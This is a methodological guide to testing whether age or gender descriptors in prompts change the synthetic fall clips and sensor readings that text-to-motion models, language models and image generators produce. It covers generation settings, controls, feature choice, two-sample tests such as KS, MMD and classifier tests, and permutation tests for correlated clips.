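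### Several clips, and a record of how they were made

Each prompt needs several clips because the output varies from run to run. Kolli and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, and Wu and colleagues generated five per prompt for their two smallest sets of prompts. With 20 templates and 18 prompts for each, ten clips per prompt come to 3,600 clips. Extra clips only make the results for the chosen templates more precise. A later section covers how many prompts a test needs.

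For models that pick tokens, including language models, the variation between runs also depends on the sampling temperature. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, it picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If there are two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$ and 62% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero it always picks the first, and repeated runs give practically the same clip. Ten such clips contain no more information than one. A high temperature produces more varied clips, in which a modest effect of age is harder to detect. The most useful setting is the one that the developer will use to make the training data, and it must be the same in every condition.

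A model's name is not enough to identify it. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of T2M-GPT that differed in how many tokens they replaced with random ones during training. Clips generated from the same text varied more in the version trained without replacements (3.285 on a standard measure) than in the one trained with half its tokens replaced (1.856). The same test could therefore need many more clips for one version than for another. The model card for Motius' *T2M-GPT*, a reimplementation, avoids this ambiguity by naming the exact weight files it uses.

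A hosted chatbot's weights are not available, and its provider can change the model at any time. Alamgeer and colleagues mention that relying on chatbot interfaces introduces variability. A tester who generates all the "young" clips in March and all the "elderly" ones in April may be comparing two versions of the chatbot. Generating clips for all the conditions in random order over the same days spreads any such change across the conditions. For every clip, the tester should save the full prompt (including any system prompt), the seed, the temperature, the date and the model version.

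Schneider and colleagues checked all 12,000 of their videos and replaced any with artifacts or implausible motion. In a test for gender and age effects, a reviewer who knows the prompt might reject a fast, hard fall as implausible for an elderly woman but accept the same fall from a young man, which would create the difference the test is meant to detect. The reviewer should therefore judge clips without seeing their prompts. The number of clips rejected in each condition is also worth reporting, because a generator that fails more often for one group is responding to the descriptor.

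### Keeping the recordings comparable

The virtual sensor's joint, orientation and sampling rate must be the same in every condition. T2M-GPT, for example, was trained on one dataset at 20 frames a second and on another at 12.5. Processing a 12.5-frame-a-second clip as if it ran at 20 multiplies the calculated accelerations by $(20/12.5)^2 = 2.56$.

Clip length is harder to equalize because T2M-GPT ends each clip by generating a special token, and a word in the prompt can change when that happens. Suppose the fall takes two seconds and the person then lies still. Lying still accounts for half the readings in a four-second clip and two thirds in a six-second clip. If the tester pools all the readings, the two distributions will differ even if the falls are identical.

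Motius' version lets the user set a fixed number of frames, but this can end a slow fall before the impact. A better method is to let the model finish each clip, record the clip's length as a result, and then take a window of equal length around the impact from each clip. If some clips end too soon, the tester has to shorten the window in all conditions.

A tester using a language model can state the length and rate in the prompt. Alamgeer and colleagues, for example, requested four seconds of data at a given rate. Four seconds should give 128 rows at 32 readings a second and 800 rows at 200. The model may not return exactly that many, so the tester has to count the rows and handle files of the wrong length the same way in every condition.

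### Negative and positive controls

For the negative control, the tester generates two batches from the same prompts and compares them as if they were two conditions. The batches need different seeds, because with the same seeds they would be identical and the control would pass even if the test were faulty.

A single negative control is not enough to check a test, because even a valid test gives p below 0.05 about one time in twenty. With 100 separate pairs of batches, about five should be significant, and more than ten would be significant only about 1% of the time. If thirty are, something is wrong, often because the analysis treats the many readings within a clip as independent.

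The positive control checks that the test can detect a difference. In the template above, the tester can replace "walks" with "runs" and keep everything else the same, including the sensor. Running produces much larger accelerations than walking, and motion captions often mention both. If the test cannot distinguish these clips, a non-significant result for "elderly" means very little. The failure could come from the generator, the sensor simulation or the statistics.

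Moving the sensor to another part of the body is a poor positive control, although Alamgeer and colleagues' test included comparisons between joints. A foot and a wrist move differently in any fall, so their readings would differ even if the generator ignored the prompt.

Kolli and colleagues ran a similar check on images. They generated pictures from prompts that stated an attribute outright, such as "a photo of a male bartender", and tested whether their software detected it. The software detected the attribute in 86% to 92% of the images, depending on the generator. A miss could mean either that the generator left the attribute out or that the software overlooked it.

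Running instead of walking is a large change, so a test that detects it may still miss the effect of age. "Walks slowly" is a control that is harder to detect, and it is more relevant if "elderly" affects the readings mainly through pace. But the tester doesn't know in advance how much the generator will slow the movement.

The tester can control the size of the difference by adding it directly to the clips. For example, they can take two batches of neutral clips and lower every peak in one batch by 0.1 g, then 0.2 g and so on, until the test reliably detects the change. This measures how sensitive the statistics are, but it bypasses the sensor simulator and the calibration, which can also remove a difference.

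With a text-to-motion model, the tester can instead change the skeleton. Making each movement in one batch take 5% longer lowers its accelerations by about 9% before gravity is added. Both batches then go through the simulator and the calibration as usual. If the test detects the 5% change in the skeletons but not in the final readings, it could also miss an effect of "elderly" of that size.

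## Choosing what to measure and which test to run

A tester with 100 three-second clips per condition has 90,000 readings for each condition. The tester can compare the raw readings on each axis, a few features of each clip (such as peak acceleration), or the vectors that a neural network calculates from the clips. This choice matters as much as the choice of test, because no test can detect a difference that is missing from the data being compared.

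### Raw readings, features and embeddings

To compare raw readings, the tester pools all the values on one axis from every clip in a condition. Lasting differences show up well. For instance, if the "elderly" people stoop, gravity changes nearly every reading on the front-to-back axis while they are upright. Short events barely affect the pool. An impact of 50 milliseconds takes up 5 of the 300 readings on each axis, or 1.7%. Even if the word "elderly" halved the force of every impact and left the other readings unchanged, the two cumulative distribution curves would be at most 0.017 apart.

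A feature condenses a clip into one number with a physical meaning. Four are particularly useful for falls (the cut-offs here are only examples):

| Feature | Calculation | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration | Largest magnitude in the clip | One jittery frame can create a false peak |
| Duration of the fall | Time from the first reading below 0.5 g to the peak | Someone who grabs a chair may never drop below 0.5 g |
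| Dominant frequency | Frequency with the most energy before the fall, such as 2 Hz for two steps a second | Three seconds of data can only separate frequencies about 0.33 Hz apart |
| Stillness after impact | Standard deviation of the magnitude between one and two seconds after the peak | The clip may end too early |

If peaks are 0.4 g lower for "elderly", the result is easy to understand and to compare with recordings of real falls. Each clip also contributes only one value per feature, so the tester does not mistake 300 neighbouring readings for 300 separate pieces of evidence. However, features only cover what someone thought to define. If "elderly" makes people reach for a wall before they fall, all four features might stay the same. A tester can also cherry-pick definitions. For example, 0.5 g and 0.6 g are both reasonable cut-offs for the start of a fall, and a tester who tries both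 can keep whichever gives the smaller p-value, so it is safer to fix the definitions in advance.

An embedding is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that a neural network calculates for a clip so that similar clips get similar vectors. It can capture patterns that are hard to define by hand, such as how the three axes change together during a stumble. But the network's training determines which clips count as similar. A network that has learned to recognise falls regardless of who is falling may have learned to ignore age. Wang and colleagues trained AttrMoGen's encoder to discard age and gender, so a tester who used it could easily miss even a clear effect of gender.

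Embeddings can also hide physical errors. *T2MBench* (2026) evaluated 14 text-to-motion models with embedding-based scores, physical measurements such as foot sliding, and 200 prompts that stated exact quantities, such as a forward speed of 2 m/s. Various models matched the general meaning of a text well, but most struggled to meet the exact quantities. Two embedding-based scores also conflicted for one model, MDM. It was consistently weak on the distance between text and motion embeddings, but strong on how often comparing embeddings identified the correct match among several candidates. Embeddings may help a tester find a difference, but the tester needs physical features to describe it.

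### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

If $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distribution curves of two sets of values, the KS statistic is

$$D = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)|,$$

where $\sup_x$ (the supremum) means the largest gap at any value of $x$. With $n$ values in one set and $m$ in the other, the result is significant at the 5% level when D exceeds approximately

$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

For 50 independent values per group, the square root is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.27. With 5,000 per group, they fall to 0.02 and 0.027. If peak accelerations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 g in both groups, a gap of 0.27 corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 g, and a gap of 0.027 corresponds to a shift of about 0.03 g.

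The formula is based on how much two curves differ by chance. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) explain in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that, for large samples under the null hypothesis, multiplying the gap between the curves by $\sqrt{nm/(n+m)}$ gives a random path that starts and ends at zero. About 5% of such paths go further than 1.358 from zero. The same threshold works for peaks in g and durations in seconds, because D depends only on the order of the values. The formula is only rough for small samples, so counting arrangements is better, as in the earlier example with eight clips.

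The threshold of 0.027 applies only if the 5,000 values are independent. Fifty clips with 100 readings each also contain 5,000 values, but neighbouring readings are so similar that this threshold would be far too low, as the next section explains.

Even with the right threshold, a KS test on raw readings ignores their order in time. In an invented example, a fall produces acceleration magnitudes of 10, 9, 2, 35, 10 and 10 m/s² as the person stands, tips over, drops, hits the floor and lies still. In reverse, the readings are 10, 10, 35, 2, 9 and 10. Both sequences contain the same six values, so their cumulative curves are identical and D is 0. Playing the skeleton's motion backwards would produce exactly these reversed readings, because the second difference stays the same when the first and last positions swap. The test therefore cannot distinguish a person falling from a person rising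 off the floor by the same motion in reverse.

The same thing can happen with realistic movements. Suppose that "young" people stumble for a second, fall and lie still, while "elderly" people fall at once and then struggle for a second to get up. If stumbling and struggling produce similar readings, the pooled distributions will be nearly the same. Stillness after impact would reveal the difference, but peak acceleration and the dominant frequency of the whole clip would not, since both stay the same when the clip is reversed.

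The KS test also compares only one variable at a time, so it can miss differences in how the axes combine. In one condition, half the people might fall forward and to the left, and half backward and to the right. In the other, half might fall forward and to the right, and half backward and to the left. On each axis alone, both conditions have half their impacts in each direction, so the test finds no difference.

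### Rare, hard impacts

The KS test is weak at detecting differences in the tails of a distribution. All cumulative curves start at 0 and end at 1, so they cannot be far apart near either end. Gaps that arise by chance are also smaller there. With 50 values per group, their standard deviation is 0.10 at the median but only 0.03 at the 98th percentile. The test uses the same threshold of 0.27 everywhere, so a gap in the tail has to be much larger relative to chance to be significant.

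For example, a tester might compare the peak accelerations of 1,000 "young" and 1,000 "elderly" clips. The peak is above 6 g in 50 of the "elderly" clips and none of the "young" ones, and the remaining clips follow the same distribution in both groups. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is then about 0.05, below the threshold of 0.061, so the difference is not significant under the KS test. Yet if the descriptor had no effect, the probability that all 50 of the hardest falls would be in one group is about one in a quadrillion.

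The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this by giving more weight to gaps near the ends. If $H$ is the cumulative curve of both groups combined, its statistic is

$$A^2 = \frac{nm}{n+m}\int \frac{(F-G)^2}{H(1-H)}\,dH.$$

The denominator is small where $H$ is close to 0 or 1, so a gap at the 98th percentile counts almost 13 times as much as an equally large gap at the median. In the example with 1,000 clips per group, $A^2$ is about 4.2, above the 5% threshold of about 2.5, so this test detects the hard falls that the KS test misses. The drawback is that the highest readings in a generated clip are also the ones most likely to come from jitter.

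Kuiper's test, another variant of the KS test, also compares the two cumulative distribution curves. It adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other, which helps when the curves cross. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), it performed best of several tests at distinguishing a bell curve from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean and variance.

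The KS test works less well in the tails of a distribution, but a good choice of feature can avoid much of this problem. Impacts are so brief that they all lie in the tail of the raw readings. If the tester uses the peak of each clip instead, ordinary impacts make up the middle of the distribution, where the KS test works well, and only unusually hard or soft falls remain in the tails.

### Tests that use distances

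The **Wasserstein distance** measures how far one set of values has to move, on average, to become the other. In one dimension, with equally many values in each set, the tester sorts both sets and averages the differences between values of the same rank:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}|.$$

In the earlier example, the four neutral peaks were 2.9, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8 g, and the four "elderly" ones were 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 g. The differences by rank are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 g, and their mean, 0.825 g, is the Wasserstein distance. Unlike D, this distance is in the same unit as the peaks, which makes it easier to interpret.

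The Wasserstein distance can also give a different p-value from the KS test. Of the 70 ways to assign the eight peaks to two groups, 4 produce a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.825 g, so the p-value is 0.057. The KS test gave 0.23 for the same clips. A tester who tries several tests and reports the most convenient one can therefore change the conclusion. The lower p-value here does not make the Wasserstein distance better in general.

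Because the Wasserstein distance uses the size of each difference, one bad value can dominate it. If an error turned the neutral peak of 3.8 g into 38 g, the distance would rise from 0.825 to 9.4 g, while D would stay at 0.75.

The distance becomes hard to estimate in many dimensions. Ramdas and colleagues note that the error in estimating it from $n$ samples shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d \geq 3$ dimensions. Halving the error takes 8 times as many clips in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. They conclude that the distance may not be a good choice for comparing multivariate data.

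The **energy distance** copes better with several features. It compares the distances between groups with the distances within them:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two random clips from one condition, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the other, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If the descriptor has no effect, a "young" clip is on average as far from an "elderly" clip as two clips of the same kind are from each other, and the result is zero. In the example with eight peaks, the average distance is 0.84 g between the groups, 0.38 g within the neutral group and 0.41 g within the "elderly" group. The within-group averages include the zero distance from each clip to itself. The result is $2 \times 0.84 - 0.38 - 0.41 = 0.89$ g.

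With several features, $\|X-Y\|$ is the straight-line distance between two points. The tester should first divide each feature by its standard deviation across all clips. Otherwise, peaks that vary by 5 m/s² would affect the distance far more than durations that vary by 0.2 seconds.

The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) uses similarity in place of distance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the average values of any function $f$ in the two groups, where $f$ comes from a class of suitably smooth functions:

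$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_f \left(\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(Y)\right).$$

The tester does not have to search through the functions, because the square of this quantity reduces to

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = s_{XX}+s_{YY}-2s_{XY}.$$

Here $s_{XX}$ and $s_{YY}$ are the average similarities between two clips from the same condition, and $s_{XY}$ is the average similarity between two clips from different conditions. A function $k$, called the kernel, scores how similar two clips are. A common choice is $k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ sets the scale. With $\gamma = 1$ g, two peaks have a similarity of 0.99 if they are 0.1 g apart, 0.37 if they are 1 g apart, and almost 0 if they are 3 g apart. A faulty peak of 38 g therefore has no more influence than one of 8 g.

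The scale $\gamma$ matters a great deal, because every clip resembles only itself if it is tiny and all clips look alike if it is huge. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a usual setting, the median distance between all pairs of clips. The type of kernel matters too. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. The kernel given above can separate such distributions.

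The MMD can also compare entire clips without reducing them to features. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) develops this approach for data in which each observation is a curve. A clip and its reversed version count as different observations, so the MMD detects a change in order that the KS test on pooled readings would miss. The tester should first align every clip on its impact, because two identical falls with impacts half a second apart would otherwise look very different when compared reading by reading.

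Ramdas and colleagues explain that every kernel corresponds to a way of measuring distance that makes the energy distance and the MMD equivalent, so a tester rarely needs both. Shuffling the condition labels many times gives a p-value for either of them, or for the Wasserstein distance, in the same way as the 70 arrangements did.

None of these refinements guarantees that a test will find a difference. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that also applies to generators. Suppose that, when given the prompt "an elderly person falls", a generator replays random clips from a store of 10,000 that the neutral prompt once produced. The two distributions differ because one can only repeat old clips. But a tester who draws 100 "elderly" clips has a 61% chance of getting 100 different ones, and in that case no statistic could distinguish them from 100 fresh neutral clips. A test can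 therefore be guaranteed to find only differences of a particular kind and size.

### Training a classifier to separate the groups

A classifier two-sample test turns the question into a guessing game. If the descriptor changes the clips, a program should be able to learn which prompt a clip came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe five steps:

1. Label each clip with its condition.
2. Shuffle the clips and split them into a training set and a test set.
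3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing.

Suppose a tester has 100 "young" and 100 "elderly" clips, trains a classifier on half of them and tests it on the other 100. If the descriptor has no effect, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution, like heads in 100 coin tosses. With 62 correct predictions the p-value is 0.01, but with 55 it is 0.18, which is not significant.

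The classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than D or the MMD. A score of 62% means the classifier does somewhat better than guessing, and 95% means it identifies the prompt for almost every clip. The tester can also look at the clips the classifier assigned most confidently and the features it relied on, which may reveal a difference nobody had thought to measure.

The disadvantage is that clips used for training cannot also count as evidence. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the test:

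$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{te}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}-\epsilon^2}}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%, $n_{te}$ is the number of test clips, $\alpha$ is the significance level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would give a significant result about 64% of the time with 100 test clips and 89% of the time with 200. A more flexible classifier may reach a higher accuracy, but it needs more training clips, which leaves fewer for the test.

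A simple classifier can be enough to detect a difference between two groups. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units to separate photographs of positive and negative facial expressions. With 201 test photographs, it detected the difference in 99.7% of trials, and it raised a false alarm in 0.2% when both groups contained the same mixture of expressions. One version of the MMD test did equally well, with a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 1.8%.

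A classifier will also use any clue that separates the groups, including irrelevant ones. If a language model writes its "elderly" readings with two decimals and its "young" ones with three, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy even if the falls themselves do not differ. The tester should therefore round all readings to the same number of decimals and cut all clips to the same length. The tester should also put all clips from one template in the same half of the split, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising particular prompts. An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is too weak or had too few examples. The positive control with running and walking helps to check this.

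### Which test to choose

| Test | Suitable data | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One feature | Simple threshold for any unit | Misses differences in the tails |
| Anderson–Darling | One feature | Detects rare, hard impacts | Also reacts to rare errors |
| Wasserstein | One feature | Gives the difference in the feature's own unit | One extreme value can dominate |
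| Energy distance | Several features | Needs few settings | Does not show which feature differs |
| MMD | Several features, whole clips or embeddings | Detects complicated differences | Depends on the kernel and its scale |
| Classifier | Any of these | Can reveal unforeseen differences | Uses up clips for training and exploits irrelevant clues |

A tester who expects "elderly" to lower the peaks overall can use the Wasserstein distance on peak acceleration, or simply compare the average peaks. The Anderson–Darling test is better for checking whether the generator produces a few extremely violent falls for one group. The energy distance suits a short list of features such as the four above. For whole clips, the MMD is usually preferable when there are only a few dozen per condition, since a classifier would need half of them for training. Gretton and colleagues report that the MMD works well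 even with far more dimensions than samples. A classifier becomes more attractive when there are thousands of clips and the tester has no clear idea of what might differ.

The KS test is a reasonable check on a single feature, and its familiarity makes results easy to reproduce. It is a poor choice as the only test on raw readings, because it ignores the order of events and is barely sensitive to the impact. The tester should decide what to measure and which test to run before seeing the results, and should report any further tests as exploratory.

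### Named attributes, as in audits of image generators

Most audits of image generators instead count how many images show a named attribute, such as a person wearing a tie. A difference in these counts is easy to interpret, but an MMD of 0.08 means little to most readers.

In a 2023 audit, Zhang and colleagues looked for 15 items of clothing and accessories in images from three generators. They wrote prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in 16 contexts, such as riding a bike, and generated five images per prompt, or 160 per generator. For each image and item, three crowd workers said whether the item was visible, and the majority answer counted. In a second setting, the prompt also named one of the items, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard", which took 2,400 images per generator.

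Their score, called GEP, is the average absolute difference between how often an item appears with women and with men:

$$\mathrm{GEP}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}|f_{\text{woman},j}-f_{\text{man},j}|.$$

| Generator | Item not named in the prompt | Item named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Zhang and colleagues warn that CogView2's score, the lowest in the first column, does not show that it presents men and women most equally. Its images were poor and showed few recognisable items for either gender, so few differences could appear. When the prompts named the items, its score was the highest of the three. A sensor-data generator can also appear to treat groups equally because its output is poor. If most of its clips contain no proper fall, the peaks will be similar for every group.

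An average of absolute differences also stays above zero when there is no real difference. With 80 images per gender, an item that has a 10% chance of appearing in any image, whatever the gender, will differ by nearly 4 percentage points on average by chance, so a score of 0.02 could easily be noise.

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty and colleagues compared paired images of men and women in the same job and included a check for this. They scored pairs of independent images of the same gender and found an average difference of 0.00. For pairs of a man and a woman, the difference in posture, activity, gaze and objects ranged from 0.42 to 0.83 standard deviations across four generators. The audit covered 20 occupations, using 50 pairs for each to find the attributes and 50 more to measure how well various methods reduced the differences.

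Chakraborty and colleagues also avoided choosing the attributes by hand. They instructed a vision-language model to describe each image without mentioning gender or age, and software grouped its phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per generator. They fixed this list before comparing men with women, so the differences they found could not influence which concepts they chose. Someone testing a sensor-data generator could do the same by looking at pilot clips without seeing the prompts, listing whatever varies between the clips, and only then comparing the conditions.

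The result still depends on who or what describes the images. For one generator, a second model answered the same questions about 800 images. Every main difference had the same direction in both models' answers, but the sizes differed. Women were shown performing a task less often than men, by 6 percentage points in one model's answers and 19 in the other's.

Two further steps in this audit also apply to falls. The first is to subtract a baseline. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the difference between men and women in plain portraits and subtracted it from the difference in each occupation. The gap between men and women in performing a task appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. For falls, a tester can subtract the effect of "elderly" on walking from its effect on falling, to see whether the word changes the fall itself or slows every movement.

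The second is to check whether opposite differences cancel out. Fair Diffusion, a method for reducing bias, lowered the overall score of one generator from 0.42 to 0.02. But when Chakraborty and colleagues added up the job-related differences, ignoring their direction, the total had risen to 129% of its original size. The method had reversed some differences, and these offset the others in the overall score. Similarly, "elderly" might raise the peak by 0.3 g in backward falls and lower it by 0.3 g in forward ones, so that the average over all falls would show no effect.

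Kolli and colleagues checked whether attributes in 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations stayed the same when the person appeared in a different setting. They called an attribute stable only if a test of its frequencies gave a p-value above 0.05 and the frequencies varied by less than 5 percentage points. The second condition prevents a large but uncertain change from being classified as stable. With enough images, though, a change of one point would be significant, and the rule would reject an attribute that is stable for practical purposes.

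Named attributes also work for falls if the generator produces a skeleton. Software can record whether a hand reaches the floor before the hip, whether the person lands on their back and whether they sit up within two seconds. If a hand lands first in 60 of 100 "young" clips and 40 of 100 "elderly" ones, the p-value is below 0.01. A researcher could also check this difference against videos of real falls.

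A result for one generator may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 put jeans on women more often than on men, while Stable Diffusion did the opposite. Kolli and colleagues found that three of their four generators drew every dancer as a woman in every setting, but the fourth, FLUX.1, did not. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked the 20 occupations by the size of the difference between men and women for each of their four generators. The correlations between these rankings were only 0.04 to 0.45, although the main differences, averaged over all occupations, went in the same direction in all four generators. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that each generator needs its own audit. Text-to-motion models and language models differ much more in how they produce sensor readings than these image generators differ in how they produce pictures, so there is even less reason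 to expect a result for one to hold for the other.

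## Getting a valid p-value from correlated time series

The KS threshold of 0.027 for 5,000 values per condition does not apply to 50 clips of 100 frames, because readings from the same clip are not independent. If a pipeline generates motion at 20 frames a second and interpolates to reach 100, four out of five readings are calculated from their neighbours and add no new information. Readings further apart in a clip are also related. For example, a stoop affects all of them until the fall begins. Clips from the same prompt also resemble each other, since they all show the same event, such as a backward slip in a kitchen.

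### What 5,000 readings are worth

The design effect measures how much information this resemblance costs. If each clip has $m$ readings, and two readings from the same clip have an average correlation of $\rho$, then the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent readings by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of readings by this factor gives the effective sample size. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on heart muscle cells, gives the example of 20 cells from each of ten animals. If the correlation between cells from the same animal is 0.5, the effective sample size of the 200 cells is only about 19.

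For 50 clips of 100 frames with $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{50 \times 100}{1 + 99 \times 0.3} = \frac{5{,}000}{30.7} \approx 163.$$

With 163 values per condition, the KS threshold rises from 0.027 to about 0.15. A tester who used 0.027 would almost always get a significant result by chance, even if the descriptor had no effect.

Adding frames to each clip hardly increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 frames in each of the 50 clips, it would be 166, and it can never exceed 50/0.3, or about 167. Using 100 clips of 50 frames would raise it to about 318 with only 5,000 readings in total.

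The threshold of 0.15 is approximate because the design effect is exact only for an average. The KS test compares the shares of readings below each value, and the correlation that matters for these shares differs from the correlation between the readings themselves. If the readings follow a bell curve, for instance, a correlation of 0.3 between readings becomes about 0.19 when the tester records only whether each one is below the median. The effective sample size is then closer to 250 and the threshold about 0.12. The tester also has to estimate $\rho$ from the clips, so the formula is useful for judging how misleading a pooled test is, but not for calculating the final p-value.

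Climate researchers have the same problem with daily temperatures. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, simulated series in which each value depends on the previous one. When consecutive values were about as strongly correlated as daily temperatures often are, the ordinary KS test gave false alarms in roughly 30% to 50% of comparisons. Lanzante also tried replacing the number of values $n$ with

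$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between neighbouring values. With $r = 0.9$, 100 frames are worth about five independent values. This worked much better, but it was too cautious and missed significant results in about 5% to 10% of cases.

The KS test's threshold depends on the values being independent, as Lanzante's simulations show. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the test to sequences of values from language models and argues that correlation only reduces its power, because the test is "distribution-free". But that term only means that the threshold does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The error had a limited effect in that paper, where the median correlation between neighbouring values was only 0.061. However, about 16% of the sequences had a correlation above 0.3 or below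 −0.3. At $r = 0.3$, the paper's formula for the effective sample size implies a false alarm rate of about 27% instead of 5%.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the effect on real results in 202 conversations between people and language models. Pooling all the turns gave 65 significant associations between properties of the text and labels such as manipulation. Only 35 remained significant when the analysis allowed for the correlation between turns, partly by resampling whole conversations. In simulations with no real association, the pooled test gave false positives in up to 71% of cases.

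### Swapping whole clips

A permutation test avoids having to estimate the correlation, because it keeps each clip intact. For matched prompts, such as the "young" and "elderly" versions of the same template, it works as follows:

1. Reduce each clip to a feature, such as peak acceleration, or treat the whole clip as one object.
2. Calculate a statistic that compares the two conditions, such as the absolute difference between their average peaks.
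3. Toss a coin for each matched pair. On heads, swap the labels of the two clips.
4. Recalculate the statistic with the new labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and let $b$ be the number of repetitions in which the statistic is at least as large as the original one.
6. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

If the descriptor has no effect, the two clips in a pair could equally have had each other's labels, so every swapped dataset is as likely as the original. Swapping whole clips keeps each clip's frames together, which preserves the correlation between them. *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) uses the same coin-toss swaps to compare two predictors, because swapping within a pair also preserves the correlation between its members.

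In an invented example, a tester has six templates and one pair of clips for each:

| Template | "Young" peak (g) | "Elderly" peak (g) | Difference (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The average difference is 0.38 g. Six pairs allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations of swaps, few enough to check them all. Only two of these, the original labels and the complete reversal, give an average difference of at least 0.38 g in either direction, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03.

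The tester can use almost any statistic. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) points out that the choice affects a permutation test's efficiency but not its validity. A tester who prefers the KS statistic D on pooled readings can therefore keep it, as long as the p-value comes from swapping whole clips and not from the usual formula.

The 1 in the numerator and denominator stands for the original labels, which are one possible arrangement. Many programs leave it out and calculate $b/B$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes p-values too small. With $B = 20$, a test at the 5% level would give a false alarm 9.5% of the time. A p-value of exactly zero is worse, because it stays significant under any correction for multiple tests. With 99 swaps for each of 72 independent tests, there is about a 50%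 chance that at least one p-value will be zero even if no descriptor has an effect.

The set of allowed swaps also matters. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the formula is valid if the rearrangements form a group, which means, among other things, that doing one allowed rearrangement after another always gives a third allowed one. Deciding whether to swap each pair by an independent coin toss meets this condition, but swapping exactly half the pairs every time does not. Hemerik and Goeman warn that a similar scheme, called balanced permutations, gives too many false alarms.

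When two prompts share seeds, swapping the outputs within each pair requires a slightly stronger assumption than equal distributions, namely that each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Changing a word in the prompt could break this symmetry by changing which seed produces which fall, even if the overall distribution stays the same. Using new seeds for each prompt avoids the problem but makes the comparison noisier.

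### Unmatched prompts and repeated clips

If the prompts are not matched, there are no pairs to swap, but with one clip per prompt the tester can shuffle the labels of all the clips, as in the first example with eight peaks. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes this version for the KS test.

When a prompt has several clips, they must all keep the same label during shuffling. With 20 prompts per condition and ten clips per prompt, the tester should shuffle the labels of the 40 prompts, not those of the 400 clips. If the peaks of two clips from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.4, the 200 clips in a condition carry only about as much information as 43 independent clips.

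Tests of language models have the same grouped structure when several questions are about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, a design effect of about nine. Miller adds that several answers to the same question are not independent either.

Matched templates with several clips per condition allow two tests. The tester can shuffle the labels of individual clips within each template, or swap all of a template's "young" clips with all its "elderly" clips. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls these within-block and whole-block exchangeability.

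Whether to shuffle individual clips within templates or swap whole sets depends on the claim. Suppose "elderly" lowers the peak by 1 g in one of 20 templates and has no effect in the others. Shuffling clips may appropriately give a tiny p-value, because the word does change the output for one prompt. Swapping whole sets will probably give a large p-value, because a single template is weak evidence about fall prompts in general. A tester who wants to make a general claim should swap whole sets.

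The same applies to different wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. The fall clips for "an elderly person" and "a 78-year-old person" from one template should therefore be treated as one unit.

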